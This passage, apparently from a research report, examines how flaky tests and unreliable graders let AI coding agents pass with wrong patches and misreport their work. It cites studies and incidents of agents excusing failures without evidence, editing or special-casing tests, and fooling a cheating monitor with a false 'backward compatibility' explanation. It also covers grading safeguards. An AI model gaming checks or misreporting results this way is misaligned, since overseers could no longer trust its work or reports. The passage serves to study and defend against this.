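The thresholds in the table apply here too, with s as the share of the model's genuine attempts that succeed. If the grader runs each patch once, a kind of patch that passes half the time earns more reward than honest attempts that succeed 20% of the time, and training will favor it. Once the model can fix more than 53% of such bugs, honest attempts earn more. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the model can't yet do.

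GRPO, the training method that compares attempts at the same task, makes this worse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, give the weight of an undetected false pass when k of K attempts pass, using a slightly different standard deviation from the one in the earlier formula:

weight = √((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk))

In a group of 16 attempts, a pass has a weight of 3.75 if it is the only one and 0.25 if 15 attempts pass. If all 16 patches are wrong and each has a 2% chance of passing, exactly one passes in about 24% of groups. Training on such a group mainly makes the model more likely to write patches like the one that passed by chance.

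Li, Wang and colleagues studied deliberate exploits rather than lucky passes. In one of their two settings, a small model could pass programming problems by supplying its own test function, which the grader then ran. They started with a version of the model that did this in about 24% of attempts. They had a fixed budget for checking passes against the real tests, and used it first on the groups of attempts with the fewest passes. The reward for a caught exploit was as far below the reward for an ordinary failure as the reward for a pass was above it. Exploits fell almost to zero within about ten training steps. When groups were chosen at random instead, with the same penalty and budget rule, exploits still made up 36% to 52% of attempts at the end of training.

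The same order of priority makes sense for lucky passes, because the formula doesn't depend on why a wrong patch passed. The penalty is riskier here, because the researchers assumed that their stronger check was reliable. An audit that reruns a flaky test will sometimes flag a correct patch, and training would then treat that patch as worse than an ordinary failure.

It is unknown whether flaky tests have taught any model to write unreliable patches, but at least one developer looks for the conditions that would allow it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers searched the model's training attempts for "inconsistent grades on identical or closely similar patches". Such a search can find an unstable check even if nobody deliberately grades the same patch twice, but it would miss a patch that passed by luck if there was no similar patch among the attempts.

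### Blaming a real failure on flakiness

Agents often explain failures away. The best measurement of this comes from *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten coding agents on 73 tasks. Each task required an agent to build a software feature and extend it over several stages. The agents could write and run their own tests but never saw the hidden tests that graded each stage.

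In 367 stages, the last test the agent ran had failed. In 321 of these (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It had first made the obvious check, running the same test on the starting code, in only 23 of the 321. Three language models labelled the transcripts by majority vote. A researcher labelled a sample without seeing their answers and agreed with them on the agent's evidence for dismissing the failure in 41 of 44 cases.

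Many of the dismissals may have been correct. Stages that ended on a failed test still passed the hidden tests of new behaviour 45.2% of the time, not much less than the 52.7% for stages that ended on a pass, so the results of the agents' own tests were evidently a poor guide to whether the new behaviour worked. A failure described as "unrelated or pre-existing" also isn't necessarily flaky, since an old bug can make a test fail on every run. The study therefore shows that agents excuse failures without evidence, but not how often they blame flakiness or how often they are wrong to do so.

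A false claim that a test failed because it is flaky would be harder to expose than a false claim that it failed because of an old bug. If the agent says an old bug makes the test fail every time, one run on the starting code will confirm or refute this. If the agent says the test fails once in 100 runs, the test will probably pass on the starting code whether or not the agent is right.

Reading the code and the logs may not show whether a failure is flaky either. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 flaky tests that operate a whole application through a browser. The test code and the log were enough to identify a cause for only 36 of them (42%). One test for a cryptocurrency exchange failed 44 times and passed three times on the same version of the code, because it was waiting for price data from a live service. If the runs were independent, someone who ran it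 six times would have had about a 67% chance of seeing only failures, and could easily have concluded that the code was broken. An agent that correctly called the test flaky would then have seemed to be making excuses.

An agent that called every failure in Chromium's records flaky would have been right nearly every time but would still have done harm. It wouldn't have to be dishonest, because it might have learned, as many developers do, that failures in this project usually mean nothing.

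In one incident in Anthropic's review, Mythos 5 reported a security flaw in which software chose between credentials in an "indeterminate" way. The user objected, and it emerged that the model had not tried to investigate this during the session. The *Mythos 5 Failure Log* quotes the model's admission about the word: "it implies we observed nondeterminism, when the truth is we never looked." This comes close to a false claim about randomness. The model used the unsupported word to invent a problem, but an agent could also use it to excuse one.

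### What studies of misreporting and cheating measured

Transluce, a research organisation, used a language model to check 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions, some from a public collection and some from its own work, for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling meant that the agent's account would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of the work, and monitor evasion meant that the agent weakened a test or review without permission. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into use.

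These figures probably understate misconduct in general, because they leave out milder cases and the judge needed strong evidence in the transcript. They may also be atypical, because one user's sessions supplied almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion. Agents that skipped tests often said that the tests concerned unrelated files or existing problems, which is close to a false appeal to flakiness, but they seldom checked whether this was true, so most of these cases remained ambiguous. The judge was also told to count an unauthorised bypass even if the check really was producing false failures, so the rate includes bypasses of both reliable and broken checks.

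*ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark, removes that ambiguity by making honest success impossible. It alters tests from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of smaller programming problems, so that they contradict the written specification. One altered test, for example, requires a function that recognises prime numbers to classify 7 as not prime. Agents are told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass means that the agent violated the specification or tampered with the tests.

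GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value had changed, and 54% of those in which a new assertion contradicted an old one. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed value. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted calls to return different results for the same input. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may be quite different.

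The altered tests require the wrong behaviour on every run. The researchers confirmed this for SWE-bench by removing any altered test that passed with the original fix or with no fix. The benchmark therefore measures how agents game a stable check. Agents that do this might well exploit an unstable check if they noticed the instability, but they might also prefer a method that works every time to one that depends on luck.

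CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards institute NIST, reviewed logs from its own evaluations in late 2025 and found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most benchmarks. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model o4-mini passed five by writing code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem, and o3 passed two after looking up a later version of the project. Attempts were much more common. Several models edited the test files, but the grader restores those files before it runs, so the edits had no effect.

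In CAISI's review, the behaviour that most resembled gambling on a check occurred in Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the agent has to find a secret string. Every model tried at least once to guess the string instead of solving the puzzle, and none succeeded. This suggests that models will try a long shot when they have little to lose by guessing. But only the guess was left to chance, because the grader would have accepted a correct one every time.

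All three studies document misreporting or the gaming of checks, but none isolates the effect of flakiness. An experiment could do this by giving agents a wrong patch and a test that passes the patch at a known rate, then comparing what they do and report with what they do and report when the test is stable.

Monitoring transcripts may not be enough to catch a false excuse. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models checked successful attempts at the SWE-bench tasks for cheating and detected between 42% and 65% of it. In one missed case, an agent reversed a correct fix to satisfy the altered test and called the change "backward compatibility", which the monitor accepted. The explanation that a test is flaky is at least as plausible, and in many projects it is usually true.

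### Safeguards and what they cost

The most effective defence against selective reporting is for someone other than the agent to run the check that determines the result, as SWE-bench and similar benchmarks already do. The agent can still run tests as often as it likes while it works, but a lucky pass in one of those runs no longer determines the result. The extra test run takes little computing time for most coding tasks, but a lot for something like a training experiment that lasts days.

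This doesn't help if the agent can resubmit without limit. Ten different wrong patches that each pass 10% of the time give the same 65% chance of acceptance as ten runs of one patch. Repeated submission with feedback may also encourage other kinds of gaming. On *ImpossibleBench*, it raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

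The verifier should therefore fix the number of runs and submissions, and the rule for combining the verdicts, before seeing any result. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025), a system for checking claims made by research agents, allows at most two retries in each phase of the work. If the same limit applied to test runs and any pass counted, a patch with a 10% pass rate would be accepted 27% of the time. A cap limits how much an agent can gain by retrying, but the acceptance rule matters more, and strict rules, such as requiring all five of five runs to pass, reject many correct patches.

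The rule also has to cover runs that crash. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of models that prove theorems, counted an attempt as a failure if the proof checker still broke down after retries. Only three attempts in one set of 7,040 were counted this way, so the choice could have lowered the success rate by at most 0.04 percentage points. Where infrastructure errors are common, the same rule would mark agents down for machine faults. Rerunning every crash is fairer to agents but gives extra chances to a patch whose failures look like infrastructure errors. Suppose a wrong patch passes 10% of runs, fails 10% and crashes in the other 80%. If the grader repeats each crashed run until it gets a pass or a fail, the patch has a 50% chance of acceptance.

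Each official run should also start in a fresh environment, so that nothing the agent changed in its own environment can affect the verdict. The Beam team graded patches in a separate environment for this reason. A fresh environment takes time to set up and doesn't make a flaky test stable.

Keeping every outcome makes it possible to see when an agent has reported only the favorable ones. Jarmak recommends a record that ties each verdict to the exact version of the patch, the check and the environment, gives every retry its own entry, and allows a third status, "indeterminate", for cases where nothing shows that the check ran on the intended patch. A pass for one version never carries over to the next. That rule would have exposed another claim in Anthropic's review, where Mythos 5 described a change as verified by that night's run although the code had changed since. Storage costs little,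 but someone has to read the record or write software that does. The record also has to include the agent's own test runs if the agent cites them as evidence.

For numerical claims, a confirmation run can replace a full history. *InfraRSI* (2026) describes a system in which agents search for faster ways to train models. The system reruns each new version and the reference version back to back on the same processors, and counts a speed-up as an improvement only if the gain exceeds the measured noise. This removes most of the benefit of picking the luckiest of many runs. It also roughly doubles the computing time for each accepted result, and if enough candidates reach the final test, some will still pass by chance.

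An agent that wants to excuse a failure should have to supply evidence. The easiest evidence to get is a run of the same test on the unchanged starting code. After a long struggle with unclear output, one of the agents in the study of wasteful behaviour set its changes aside, reran the test and found that the environment had caused the failure. The industrial system in *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (2026) sorts every error message from its validation service before attempting a repair. It retries temporary faults, doesn't count missing parts of the test environment against the agent, and sends only genuine errors back for correction. But when a later test fails, the system keeps a repair if the test then passes, so it could keep a useless change if the test passed by chance.

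Getting good evidence about rare failures can take many runs. If a test fails 1% of the time on the starting code and a patch raises this to 5%, a team needs about 280 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few teams will do that for every patch. Kim and colleagues suggest a few reruns for each change, more in nightly testing, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness. Under this plan, a real but rare bug can still get through the early stages, and the agent that caused it may have finished its work long before anyone finds out.

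Agents also need an acceptable way to say that they don't know. When *ImpossibleBench* let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option slightly reduced performance on the ordinary tasks, and someone has to answer the requests. Similarly, an agent that suspects a flaky test could be allowed to list every run and leave the cause open without penalty. An agent might overuse this to avoid hard work, so the verifier would still have to investigate some cases itself.
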